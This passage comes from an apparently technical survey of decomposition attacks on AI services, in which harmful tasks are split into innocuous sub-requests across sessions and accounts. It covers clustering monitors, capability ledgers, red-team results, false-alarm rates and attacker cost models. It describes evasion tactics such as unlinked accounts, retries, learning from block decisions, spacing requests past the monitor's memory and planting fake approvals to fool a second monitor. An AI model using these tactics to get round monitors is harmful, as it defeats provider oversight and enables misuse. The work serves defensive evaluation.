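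*TwinGate* adds a theoretical argument that evasion becomes intractable as an attack grows. Each new piece must keep its distance from every earlier one. Suppose each earlier piece rules out a fraction γ of the usable wordings, roughly independently of the others. The attacker then needs about

1 / (1 − γ)^(i − 1)

tries to find a wording for piece number i. This grows exponentially, but from a low start. If γ is one half, the sixth piece takes about 32 tries and all six together about 63, which is not many for an automated attacker. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem.

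Two features of the tests favour the defence. First, the benign requests were general traffic and harmless tasks split into steps, with no matched controls, so the 0.2 per cent does not show how often the system would turn away an honest user who wants the same piece as an attacker. Second, all the malicious pieces came from one attack program running three splitting models. When the researchers left one of these models out of training, the system did only slightly worse on its attacks, but the training data still included attacks from a closely related model. A later section describes how Sun and colleagues, led by *TwinGate*'s first author, Bowen Sun, retested the system under harder conditions in their work on unlinkable identities.

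Storage limits how far back the system can check. One graphics processor with 40 gigabytes of memory holds about 6 million requests, and a service that receives 1,000 a second would fill it in 100 minutes. To keep older evidence, the system merges similar entries and drops those that have gone longest without a match. In a test that spaced the pieces of each attack as far apart as possible, detection stayed close to its full level when the store could hold a quarter of the traffic, but weakened noticeably at 15 per cent.

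### Keeping a ledger of released capabilities

While retrieval looks for requests that seem related, a ledger records what the service has already given away, whatever the requests looked like. In the version that Sun and colleagues formalise, the provider starts with a catalogue of protected tasks and the pieces each one needs. Each time the service answers a request, the defence works out which piece the answer supplies and adds it to the ledger. Blocked answers add nothing. If the next answer would complete a set, the defence withholds it. An attacker who needs six pieces could therefore collect five but never the sixth.

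This works only if the provider knows the dangerous tasks in advance and can recognise each piece however it is worded. Sun and colleagues built several versions that differ in how they recognise pieces. One uses a language model to file each request under a capability and then judge the whole ledger. Another compares each request with 365 stored descriptions of pieces. A third receives the exact answer key, to show how a ledger would do with perfect recognition.

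Even if a provider can recognise every piece of a harmful task, it has to decide which users' requests to track together. If it tracks each account separately, an attacker can split a six-piece task across six accounts. Pooling requests across the whole service would prevent this, but honest users would soon request all the pieces between them. Once five customers have each asked for a different piece, the provider would refuse the next honest person who asks for the sixth.

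As a reference point, Sun and colleagues include an oracle, a ledger with advance knowledge of who will combine the answers. It would stop every attack on the catalogued tasks and block no honest user. But it relies on information about what people do with the answers outside the service, which the requests don't contain. Sun and colleagues trace the idea of separating record-keeping from judgement to a system called Paranoid Monitors. They note that its good results, like those of other conversation-level systems, came from settings where the monitor could see the whole history over which the attacker combined answers.

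### Clustering conversations across accounts

The most fully tested design for attacks from many accounts is the clustering monitor that Brown and colleagues published in May 2026. It adds up the faint signs of a common goal that the pieces of an attack may share, and it handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the conversation so far and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
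2. An encoder turns the same text into an embedding.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centre of every existing cluster. If the closest centre is near enough, the conversation joins that cluster and shifts its centre a little. If not, the conversation starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps a list of its suspicious conversations, without duplicates, in order of score.
4. A second monitor reads the request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations in the cluster, and allows or refuses it. This step happens only when the request has a high score that falls short of outright refusal, or when the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions.

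A cluster has enough evidence when its highest scores add up to more than a set threshold and enough of its conversations each pass a minimum score. Suppose the minimum is 0.3 and the five highest scores must total more than 1.8. Five conversations that score 0.4 each would total 2.0 and trigger the second monitor, although a monitor that read any one of them alone would not flag it. A cluster with one conversation at 0.7 and four at 0.1 would not trigger it, because the scores total only 1.1 and only one conversation passes the minimum.

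Comparing requests with cluster centres keeps the system fast enough to act before the service answers. If a million stored conversations form 10,000 clusters, each new request needs 10,000 comparisons instead of a million. Most requests never reach the second monitor, and for about 99 per cent of them the delay is close to that of a standard monitor. The provider has to store and compare text from all its users. It also needs session labels to tell whether evidence comes from one session or several, but it doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person.

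Brown and colleagues tested the monitor against an attack in which gpt-oss-120b, an open model, split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering jobs and gave them to separate GPT-5.2 agents. The open model solved none of ten hard exercises alone, but 36.7 per cent with the agents' help. It solved only slightly more, 40 per cent, when it didn't hide the purpose of the jobs. The researchers mixed 50 such campaigns into benign conversations from programming agents and web chats, with 10 or 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, and repeated the test five times with new benign samples. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini.

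| Benign traffic, relative to attack traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Clustering, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering, loose setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard, loose setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

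At 100 times the traffic, clustering caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100 than the standard monitor at the same false-alarm rate. To catch 85 per cent of campaigns, it raised fewer than half as many false alarms as the standard monitor. Part of this improvement may come from having a second monitor look again at doubtful requests. A fairer comparison would also give the standard monitor a second look at these requests, but without the evidence from other accounts.

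Performance fell as benign traffic grew. Catching about 85 per cent of campaigns meant refusing around 3 per cent of benign conversations at the lower traffic level and 4.3 per cent at the higher. Brown and colleagues write that the advantage over the standard monitor narrows at very large scale, although the operating points in the table don't clearly show this. Even the larger test had about one harmful conversation for every 100 benign ones, and the harmful share on a public service is probably much smaller.

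The results also depend on the choice of benign traffic. The test policy forbade the kind of exploit work found in hacking competitions, and most of the benign users were doing ordinary programming or browsing. The benign users most comparable to the attackers would be honest security specialists who examine suspicious files or test their employer's systems. Their work would fall into the same clusters as the attacks, so the monitor might refuse them far more often than the overall rate suggests.

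### What two months of red-teaming found

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack successive versions of the monitor for two months. They produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. They had white-box access, meaning they could see how the defence worked. A dashboard showed them each request's suspicion score and cluster, and they could clear the monitor's memory or open new sessions at any time. Their targets were hacking exercises that GPT-5.2 could solve but weaker models generally could not, so that successes would show uplift.

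The team found two weaknesses. First, superficial changes in naming and vocabulary could put related pieces in neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster contained enough evidence and the second monitor intervened late. Brown and colleagues responded by comparing each request with a set of related clusters, rather than only the nearest one as in earlier versions. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and repeatedly triggered false alarms, which hurt honest users. The final version removes duplicates, ranks the remaining entries by suspicion and shows the second monitor only the top ones.

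The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which the team split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82 per cent) in which the team planted text, such as fake approvals, to mislead the second monitor. Neither figure measures how well the system handles the distributed attack that Brown and colleagues designed it for.

The exercise also showed that the monitor catches ordinary jailbreaks. People developing a jailbreak try many variants, often from different accounts, and the variants fall into the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas a longer history within one conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens. A defence with memory makes trial and error riskier for the attacker. It is unclear how large this effect would be on a public service, because six people sending 100,000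 attacks probably gave the monitor much denser evidence than one careful attacker would.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the pieces, or who has strong jailbreaks, can still hide evidence and complete part of a task. A later section discusses the general red-teaming question of whether two months of effort by six people is a good stand-in for such an attacker.

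### Why rare attacks make false alarms expensive

Even a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2 per cent can make most flags wrong when the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is low. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and a detector catches 80 per cent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It flags 80 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 benign conversations, so only 80 of its 10,079 flags, or about one in 126, are correct.

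If the service blocks everything the detector flags, it also blocks 9,999 benign conversations. If it sends the flags to human reviewers instead, they read about 125 benign conversations for each attack. For half the flags to be correct, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall 125-fold, to about 0.008 per cent. None of the published results above comes close to that rate. At the clustering monitor's strict setting, the same service would refuse about 14,700 benign conversations.

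Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore misleading when it is measured on a test with many attacks. Llama-3.1-8B reached a precision of 91.2 per cent in Liao and colleagues' retrieval test. If half the test requests were harmful, as in the agent part of DecomposedHarm, that corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 7.4 per cent. With one harmful request in 10,000, only about one in every thousand of the same detector's flags would be correct. An evaluator should report the false-alarm rate so that a provider can work out the precision for its own traffic.

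*TwinGate* wrongly flags under 0.2 per cent of requests and the clustering monitor wrongly flags 1.47 per cent of conversations, so the two rates are not directly comparable. If errors are independent, a rate of 0.2 per cent per request gives a 3.9 per cent chance of at least one false alarm over twenty requests. The two systems may therefore be about equally disruptive to people who hold long conversations.

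A second check can greatly raise precision. Suppose the 10,079 flags go to a second monitor that confirms 90 per cent of the attacks and 1 per cent of the benign conversations. It confirms 72 attacks and about 100 false alarms, so roughly two in five of its flags are correct. This gain in precision makes escalation attractive in the clustering design. However, the calculation assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Both may flag an honest request that looks exactly like a piece of an attack, so the remaining false alarms probably affect mostly people whose legitimate work is close to the harmful task.

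### When does a flag still help?

A monitor can correctly identify an attack too late to be useful. Nobody can recall stolen data once it has left, for example, so evaluators need to record when a monitor flags an attack as well as whether it does. Brown and colleagues measure time to detection as the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. If the monitor misses a campaign, they record the campaign's full length. At 100 times the traffic, their tail measure, TTD99, fell from 37.2 harmful steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with clustering.

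This fall of about a third doesn't necessarily mean that the clustering monitor acted sooner on the campaigns it caught. Judging by its label, the figure appears to be a 99th percentile, the value that 99 per cent of campaigns stay below. The clustering monitor missed 15 per cent of campaigns in this setting and the standard monitor missed about 32 per cent, so the figure probably depends heavily on how long the missed campaigns ran. Reporting the median time among caught campaigns alongside the share caught would show separately whether the monitor caught attacks earlier and whether it caught more of them.

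Pramod and colleagues instead define a harm window, the period in which a flag would be useful. It opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when the agent carries out the action that achieves the attacker's goal. In one of their examples, an agent commits to sending a deceptive email at message 25, uses the passwords that come back, and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag between those two messages counts as well timed. A first flag at message 71 would be too late to prevent anything, and one at message 1 would interrupt a conversation in which nothing harmful had happened.

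By this measure the conversation monitors look much weaker. The monitor with Chen and colleagues' prompt flagged 94.4 per cent of the harmful conversations, but placed its first flag inside the window in only 13.6 per cent of them. The best design, in which one model picked out the relevant quotations and another scored them, reached 49.5 per cent. These figures are somewhat generous, because Pramod and colleagues chose the thresholds using the test conversations. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand, Gemma's scores fell by about 12 points on average.

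Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. For a provider mainly concerned with security, that is much better than flagging too late, because an early block still stops the attack and the test separately limits false alarms on benign conversations. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found that most responded to preparatory steps, while only one had nothing harmful before it. The low scores therefore show that the monitors often reacted before there was any harmful action the provider could point to, not that most attacks got through. This matters if the provider has to justify the block.

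Monitors also tend to react to harmful language when nothing harmful is happening. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent instead refuses to continue. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors instructed to judge its actions still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these conversations on most of the models tested, which adds to reviewers' work without preventing any harm.

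The exact edges of each window are uncertain. A language model chose where each window opens, and in a check on 40 conversations a second model picked the same message only 67.5 per cent of the time. If monitors may flag up to four messages early, five designs score 14 to 27 points higher and their ranking doesn't change, so the comparison between designs is more reliable than any single percentage. The conversations are fixed, so the benchmark doesn't test an attacker who responds to the monitor.

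A harm window defined by the agent's actions suits attacks that an agent carries out inside the service. It fits less well when the attacker only collects answers and does the harmful part elsewhere, because the agent may never take a harmful action. In that case, the defence needs to act before the service releases the last piece the attacker needs. *TwinGate* first blocks an attack at request 2.65 on average, and whether that is early enough depends on the length of the attack. Tasks in the agent part of DecomposedHarm have three to thirteen sub-requests, with a median of seven. Losing the third piece may ruin a seven-piece plan, but if the plan has only three pieces, the attacker already has two and may be able to work out the last one alone.

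## What does a better-resourced attacker have, and what does it cost?

Every test result depends on the attacker used in the test, who had a particular splitting program and local model and a few runs per task. Real attackers may have more attempts, more accounts, a stronger model, more skilled people, more time, better knowledge of the defence, or access to several AI services. These resources vary separately. For example, a criminal group may have hundreds of stolen accounts but nobody who understands chemistry. An evaluator therefore needs to state how much of each resource the test attacker had.

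### What an attacker can have more of

**Attempts.** A test that sends each sub-request only once treats a block as the end of the attack. Sun and colleagues tested the effect of retries on a defence that compares requests with stored descriptions of dangerous pieces. In a setting chosen to favour the defence, it stopped every attacker who had one attempt per piece, but only about 1 per cent of those who had two. An evaluator can report the attack success rate at several limits, such as one, two, five and twenty attempts per piece, and include failed attempts in the cost.

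**Unlinked accounts.** A defence that keeps one record per account relies on the whole attack staying in one account. The evaluator can measure how much this matters by spreading the same requests over one, two, six and fifty groups of accounts, where a group is a set of accounts that the service can link together. The number of logins is a poor measure, because the service may recognise fifty accounts that share a payment card as one group.

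If a defence is tested with only one local model, the results may not hold for attackers who have a better one. The Gemma results showed that a larger model can turn a nearly useless attack into a successful one. Evaluators can run the same tasks with several local models, including the strongest open model available, and report the date of the tests. They also need to record the computing power used in each run, since not every attacker can run the largest models.

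**Skilled labour.** Most published attacks use a program to split the task, which assumes that a program does this as well as a person. A specialist may know which facts are missing, notice a wrong answer, or see a way to divide the task that a general model would not propose. Cisco Talos found that lack of skill still limited what the criminals in its logs achieved, so a few expert hours may help an attacker more than many accounts. The evaluator can log hours by type of expertise and report success after, say, 10 and 100 hours. It helps to log hours spent getting past the defence separately from hours spent using the answers, because a stronger monitor increases only the former.

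**Time.** Tests often compress a campaign into minutes and leave the defence unchanged throughout. An attacker with months available may space out requests until the defence has discarded the earlier ones, or wait for a better open model. The provider can also use those months to retrain its monitor and investigate old flags. Testers can measure how long a campaign the defence can handle by replaying the same requests at different intervals, with a realistic volume of stored requests.

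**Knowledge of the defence.** A test that fixes all the attacker's requests in advance leaves out what he could learn from being blocked. Sun and colleagues gave a standard learning program only the allow-or-block decisions on its own requests. Its median success rate was 99.4 per cent, compared with 47.2 per cent for an attacker who kept to one approach. An evaluator can repeat the test with an attacker who sees no decisions, one who sees only the decisions, one who has read a published description of the defence, and one who sees its internal scores, as Brown and colleagues' red team did.

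**Several providers.** Tests usually send every piece to the same service, so in principle its records contain the whole attack. If the attacker gets two of six pieces elsewhere, a ledger that triggers only on the sixth piece will never trigger. The evaluator can simulate this by removing some pieces from the traffic passed to the defence. The attacker working without the protected service should also have access to the other providers, because otherwise the test counts help he could get from a competitor as uplift from the service.

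An attacker can often make up for a shortage of one resource with another. If he knows the defence well, he needs fewer attempts, and if he has a strong model, he may be able to split the task into fewer pieces. An evaluator therefore has to add up the spending on all resources over the whole campaign. Sun and colleagues allow a campaign to cover either a single task or a fixed set of tasks. This matters when an attacker uses the same accounts for several tasks, because the cost per task is then lower than a test of one task suggests.

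### How to choose a budget from the threat

An evaluator can't test an unlimited attacker, so the test needs a budget that fits the threat. Three amounts limit what a rational attacker would spend on getting help from a service:

- what the completed task is worth to him, multiplied by the chance that completing it brings him that benefit
- what he can afford
- the price of the cheapest other way to get the same help.

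A reasonable starting point is the lowest of three amounts: what the attacker expects to gain, what it can raise, and what it would cost to get the same result another way. Suppose a fraud group hopes to make $200,000 using software that the service would refuse to write. With the software, the group has a one-in-ten chance of making the money, so the software is worth about $20,000. The group can raise $50,000, but a dishonest contractor would write the missing part for $8,000. A test of the defence against this group should therefore cover attackers who spend up to about $8,000. Testing only up to $500 would leave out most of what the group might do, and testing at $1 million would show little about this group, because it would have hired the contractor instead.

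The calculation works less well for attackers who don't want money. For someone who wants to kill many people, success has no useful price, so his budget is limited by what he can raise. He may also have no cheaper route, because few contractors would knowingly take the work. For the most harmful parent tasks, an evaluator should therefore base the budget on what the attacker can afford, with a wide margin.

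The number of attackers also matters. If 50 groups each run four campaigns a year, a defence that stops 98 per cent of campaigns still lets four through each year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the harm from each of nine kinds of cyberattack by combining the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The starting values, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, come from threat reports, past cases and expert review.

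Murray and colleagues also show how uncertain such inputs are. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change one of the scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI abilities became more advanced. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. An evaluator who relies on similar estimates should therefore test a range of budgets and report the budget at which the defence begins to fail.

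### Do RAND's levels transfer?

The research organisation RAND (2024) published a scale of attackers that could help an evaluator choose a budget. Its five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, describe the resources an attacker can bring to a single operation. RAND developed the levels to assess the threat of model weight theft. Weights are the learned numbers that give an AI model its abilities.

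| Level | Kind of operation | Roughly comparable to | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempt | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional but opportunistic | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading state-level institution | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
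| OC5 | Top-priority operation by such an institution | 1,000 specialists for years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels give evaluators, companies and governments a common vocabulary, and researchers have already used them for other problems. Murray and colleagues use them to model AI misuse, such as ransomware at OC3 and infrastructure disruption at OC4. A later RAND report matches levels of protection for algorithmic insights (the know-how behind AI models) to the same five capacities.

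For decomposition attacks, the main problem with the scale is that it combines funding, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one number. Each level by definition has all the capacities of the levels below it, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. But a group with stolen accounts and no chemist has more access than a lone chemist and less skill, so a defence could stop either one and fail against the other.

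RAND also puts the misuse of legitimate access to a model outside the report's scope. Its experts rated how feasible it is for each level of attacker to reach or copy the weights in 38 ways, including password theft, bribery and armed break-ins. Those ratings don't measure how likely each attacker is to get six harmless-looking questions past a monitor. Each rating covers a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations are likely.

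The best-resourced attackers may not need decomposition. A state that steals the model's weights can run the model without restrictions and needs only the computing power to do so. Theft may therefore be cheaper than decomposition, in which case a stronger monitor would add little protection unless the provider also secured the weights.

Another reason money is a poor measure of such attackers is that they may already have some of what they need. In an example from RAND, a way to break into a web browser is estimated to cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has one can use it again for much less. The same applies to accounts and identities that an intelligence service already maintains.

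The levels are therefore useful names for threats, but an evaluator still needs to list the attacker's resources. For example, an evaluator might define an OC2 attacker as having 200 attempts, 20 unlinked accounts, the best open model that runs on one rented server, 150 hours of skilled work, six weeks, the published description of the defence and access to two other providers. These numbers are illustrative. Someone who disagrees with an item in such a list can ask for another run with that item changed.

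### What would a campaign cost?

Suppose an attacker needs four pieces, and each attempt to obtain one passes the monitor with probability 0.3. Each piece takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 13.3. If every attempt requires a fresh account that costs $10, the average total is about $133. If every attempt requires a new verified identity that costs $500, the total is about $6,700. On RAND's scale, an amateur could afford the first total, and the second is still within an OC2 budget.

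All these inputs are assumptions, including the two prices. The calculation also assumes that:

- the attacker knows which four pieces he needs and has no other source for any of them
- attempts succeed independently, and the chance doesn't change as the monitor sees more of them
- every answer that passes is correct and usable
- the attacker uses each account only once, and never runs out of accounts at the same price
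- labour, computing power and the service's own fees cost nothing.

The average is 13.3 attempts, but the number an attacker needs varies a good deal with luck. An attacker with 13 accounts completes the task only about 58 per cent of the time. An attacker who wants at least a 90 per cent chance needs 21 accounts, which cost $210 at the lower price and $10,500 at the higher. An evaluator who sets the budget at the average cost would therefore miss many of the successes of an attacker willing to spend half as much again.

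Labour costs change the result most when accounts are cheap. Suppose each attempt takes a specialist half an hour at $100 an hour. The table adds this $50 to the cost of each attempt and covers monitors of different strengths.

| Chance that an attempt passes | Expected attempts | $10 accounts | $10 accounts plus labour | $500 identities | $500 identities plus labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.0 | $40 | $242 | $2,020 | $2,222 |
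| 0.3 | 13.3 | $133 | $800 | $6,667 | $7,333 |
| 0.1 | 40 | $400 | $2,400 | $20,000 | $22,000 |
| 0.03 | 133 | $1,333 | $8,000 | $66,667 | $73,333 |

With $10 accounts, labour makes up five sixths of the total, so a defence that wastes the attacker's time is more effective than one that only takes away his accounts. With $500 identities, labour is a small part of the total. Planning the split and combining the answers would add a fixed cost to every row. Twenty hours of this work would add $2,000, 15 times the original $133.

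The first row may be the most realistic for a well-made attack. If the monitor can't distinguish the attacker's requests from matched controls, and blocks no more than 1 per cent of those controls (Sun and colleagues' limit), about 99 per cent of his requests pass and he needs about four attempts. The monitor then adds almost nothing to his costs, but raising the price of an account from $10 to $500 still multiplies his account bill by 50.

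### How providers can raise the price

Identity checks aim to make each additional account harder to get. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through its API, which lets other companies' software use a model. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected the check to rely on government photo ID from permitted countries and to tie each developer to one organisation. That tie would matter for decomposition attacks because it would make it harder for one person to become several customers. However, an analyst quoted by IT Brew (2025) pointed out that the check verifies the organisation and not each user. Several people can therefore still share one verified account, and their requests may reach the provider as a single group.

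Trusted-access programmes relax a service's restrictions for people who prove who they are and why they need sensitive help. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has had two tiers since August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

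Under the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply if they have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on systems, gives access to specialised cybersecurity models, and is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI reduces refusals on its Astra models only for Red, so customers must pass the stricter checks to get the strongest help. Customers on either tier may not resell access or share it with outsiders.

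Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Defense Access is open to individuals and organisations. Red Team Access, limited to 75 approved users, and Specialized Access, limited to 25, are for organisations only. A small security-testing firm without the usual accreditations can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic and the US government review those applications together. An attacker who wanted a false identity for the higher tiers would need time and credible people as well as money, so a dollar price alone understates the difficulty.

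Both programmes also protect verified accounts from theft. OpenAI requires individual users to have a key that can't be copied to another device. Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it no longer accepts long-lived keys for Defense Access. These rules shorten the useful life of a stolen key, which would otherwise be a cheaper way to get access than passing the identity check.

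Trusted access can also ease the conflict over matched controls. If most honest security specialists move to a verified tier, the provider can refuse more of the sensitive requests that come from unverified accounts. But this works only for pieces that look sensitive. OpenAI's standard tier still supports ordinary code review and software repair, which it must do to be useful to programmers. An attacker who splits a task into ordinary programming jobs may never need the verified tier. An evaluator should therefore test how much of each parent task an attacker can complete from the unverified tier alone.

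Rate limits, which cap how many requests an account may send in a given period, have a narrower effect. An attack with six sub-requests fits within a limit of 100 a day. The limit matters more to an attacker who uses hundreds of trials to learn what the monitor allows, or who runs a whole intrusion through the service. Honest customers with heavy workloads also reach the limit, so a provider may do better to restrict repeated attempts after a block than to restrict total use.

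A ban forces the attacker to replace an account after a block. In the example with a pass rate of 0.3, an attacker who is never banned needs only four $10 accounts, one per piece, which cost $40. If every block leads to a ban, the attacker needs 13.3 accounts, so bans multiply the cost by 3.3. With a pass rate of 0.99, bans add only about 1 per cent to the cost. Banning every flagged user also hurts many honest users, because most flags are wrong when attacks are rare.

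### What price cannot solve

*The Sybil Attack* (John Douceur, 2002) examines how to stop one participant from posing as many in a computer network whose members don't know one another. Every identity could be required to prove that it has some resource, such as computing power, but this only limits a participant to as many identities as his resources can support, so someone with 100 times the minimum required of an honest member can present about 100 identities. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise he can use the same computer to pass them one after another. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks remain possible except under unrealistic assumptions.

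The same reasoning applies to account prices. If a student can afford one account, a criminal group can afford many. An AI provider has an advantage over Douceur's networks because it can act as the central authority and check passports, but only for its own customers. A person with one verified identity at each of four providers can still divide a task among them, and each provider will see only part of it unless they share records.

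### What the checks cost honest users

Identity checks reduce every applicant's privacy to restrict a few. Individuals who apply to Anthropic's programme need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI uses government ID and bank-style know-your-customer checks for individual members. Anthropic also generally requires participants to let it keep their data so it can look for misuse. Stateful defences need these records, but those records cover some of the most sensitive work that security teams do. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have a data-retention exemption for certain models. A monitor that relies on stored requests may have little data on those customers to analyse.

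The checks also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind the result. After a technical error in its process, the company removed access from some individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. Users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may permanently lose their accounts. Independent researchers can't apply for the higher tier at either company.

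The usual false-alarm rate leaves out people who fail an identity check or decide not to hand over a passport, because they never send a request that a monitor could wrongly block. A provider could therefore report a lower false-alarm rate just by admitting fewer people. Evaluators can correct for this by also reporting how many legitimate applicants the provider refuses, how long approval takes and which countries it excludes. Anthropic's target approval times are two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, although it says Red Team Access reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

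### Why a budget goes out of date

Even an accurate budget describes an attacker only at one point in time. Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's monitor. If the lag holds, models that attackers can run on their own machines will soon have much of the capability that providers withhold today.

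A better local model may split tasks and use the answers more effectively, which makes the remaining sub-requests more valuable to the attacker. He may also need fewer of them, which lowers the cost of the attack. If the attacker in the cost example can work out two of the four pieces himself, the expected number of attempts falls from 13.3 to 6.7, and the cost of verified identities falls from about $6,700 to $3,300. Once his model can do the whole task, he no longer needs the service and its defence can't stop him, so for such tasks a defence only delays the harm.

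The four-month lag is an average, and open models may catch up faster in programming than in laboratory biology. The largest ones also need hardware that a lone attacker may struggle to pay for. An evaluator can allow for this by specifying the local model and hardware in the attacker's budget, and repeating the test when a clearly stronger open model appears. In the meantime, a provider can have one of its own models, with refusals removed, plan the attack. If that model is about as capable as the open models expected a few months later, the result gives an early estimate of how long the defence will hold.

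## Is there a limit to what any monitor can achieve?

The cost estimates above are based on a monitor of fixed strength, for example one that lets 30 per cent of attempts through. A better monitor would raise the attacker's costs by letting fewer through, but two theoretical results limit how far a provider can lower the pass rate without also turning away many honest users. One concerns how much an attacker can learn from a fixed number of answers, and the other concerns a monitor that can't tell which users' answers will be combined.

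### A guarantee for a fixed number of questions

Glukhov and colleagues, who measure an attack by how much more confident the attacker becomes in the forbidden answer, call this gain a leak. If he gives the correct answer a probability p before the attack and p′ after it, the leak is

leak = p′ × log(p′ / p),

in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The logarithm grows with the factor by which his confidence has risen, and the multiplication by p′ gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. A rise from 10 to 90 per cent leaks about 2.9 bits. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent leaks only 0.03 bits, although confidence grows ninefold in both cases. In one of their runs, a small open model gave the correct option of a hazardous multiple-choice question a probability of 10 per cent. After three permitted questions to a larger model it gave 98.5 per cent, a leak of about 3.3 bits.

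To limit the leak, the provider puts a mechanism between the model and the user that may pass on, change or withhold each answer. The guarantee covers k questions. Whatever the attacker believed beforehand, and whichever k questions he picks, his expected gain about any forbidden answer must stay below a chosen limit. Nobody can check every combination of k questions, so Glukhov and colleagues derive a bound from single answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most

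kε + (a term for how the answers depend on one another).

The extra term is zero in some cases, such as when the answers are statistically independent given the forbidden answer. The limit then grows in proportion to the number of questions, so a provider that expects twice as many questions must halve the leak it allows from each to keep the same limit.

The simplest mechanism that meets the guarantee returns the real answer with probability t and a safe stock reply, such as a refusal, the rest of the time. Here t equals ε, the leakage allowed per answer, divided by the most that one uncensored answer could leak. Suppose an uncensored answer can leak up to 0.5 bits and the provider will tolerate 0.6 bits over six questions, with no extra term. Each answer may then leak 0.1 bits, so t is 0.2 and honest users get a real answer to one question in five. If the attacker can ask 60 questions,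 t falls to 0.02 and honest users get a real answer to one question in 50.

A better mechanism might lose less, but Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on usefulness for all mechanisms of this kind. An honest user can learn much more than ε only if the forbidden answer does not determine what he wants to know, or if the reply makes an attacker more confident of something harmless. A doctor who treats poisonings may want the same facts as a poisoner, and the mechanism must then withhold them from both.

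Their experiments suggest that removing the dangerous knowledge from the model doesn't avoid the problem. They used 744 hazardous questions that guard models flagged when asked directly, and split each into up to six sub-questions. Splitting extracted more information than PAIR, an automated jailbreak, and set off the filters less often. It worked about as well on a Llama model they had trained to forget hazardous knowledge, although the training cut the model's own score on the full question set from 66.0 to 37.5 per cent.

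The guarantee is hard to use in practice. The provider needs a list of forbidden questions and the largest leak that any permitted answer could cause, and nobody has shown how to compute that for a general-purpose assistant. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a real attacker may learn far less. For decomposition attacks the main difficulty is the number k, which covers the attacker's questions from all his accounts. A provider that can't link the accounts doesn't know when the attacker has used up his k questions.

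### Two worlds with the same traffic

Sun and colleagues study this difficulty. Besides matched controls and linkable groups, their argument uses the concept of an access coalition, a party that can combine all the answers it receives. An attacker with six unlinked accounts is one coalition in six linkable groups, while six honest customers with one account each are six coalitions, also in six groups. The provider sees the groups but not the coalitions, because coalitions combine the answers outside the service.

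They then imagine a monitor better than anyone could build. It has a record of every request so far and every linkable group, has unlimited computing power, and can identify which piece each answer would supply. The only information it lacks is what future requests will be and who belongs to each coalition. No real monitor working from the same traffic can do better, because the ideal monitor could always make the same decisions.

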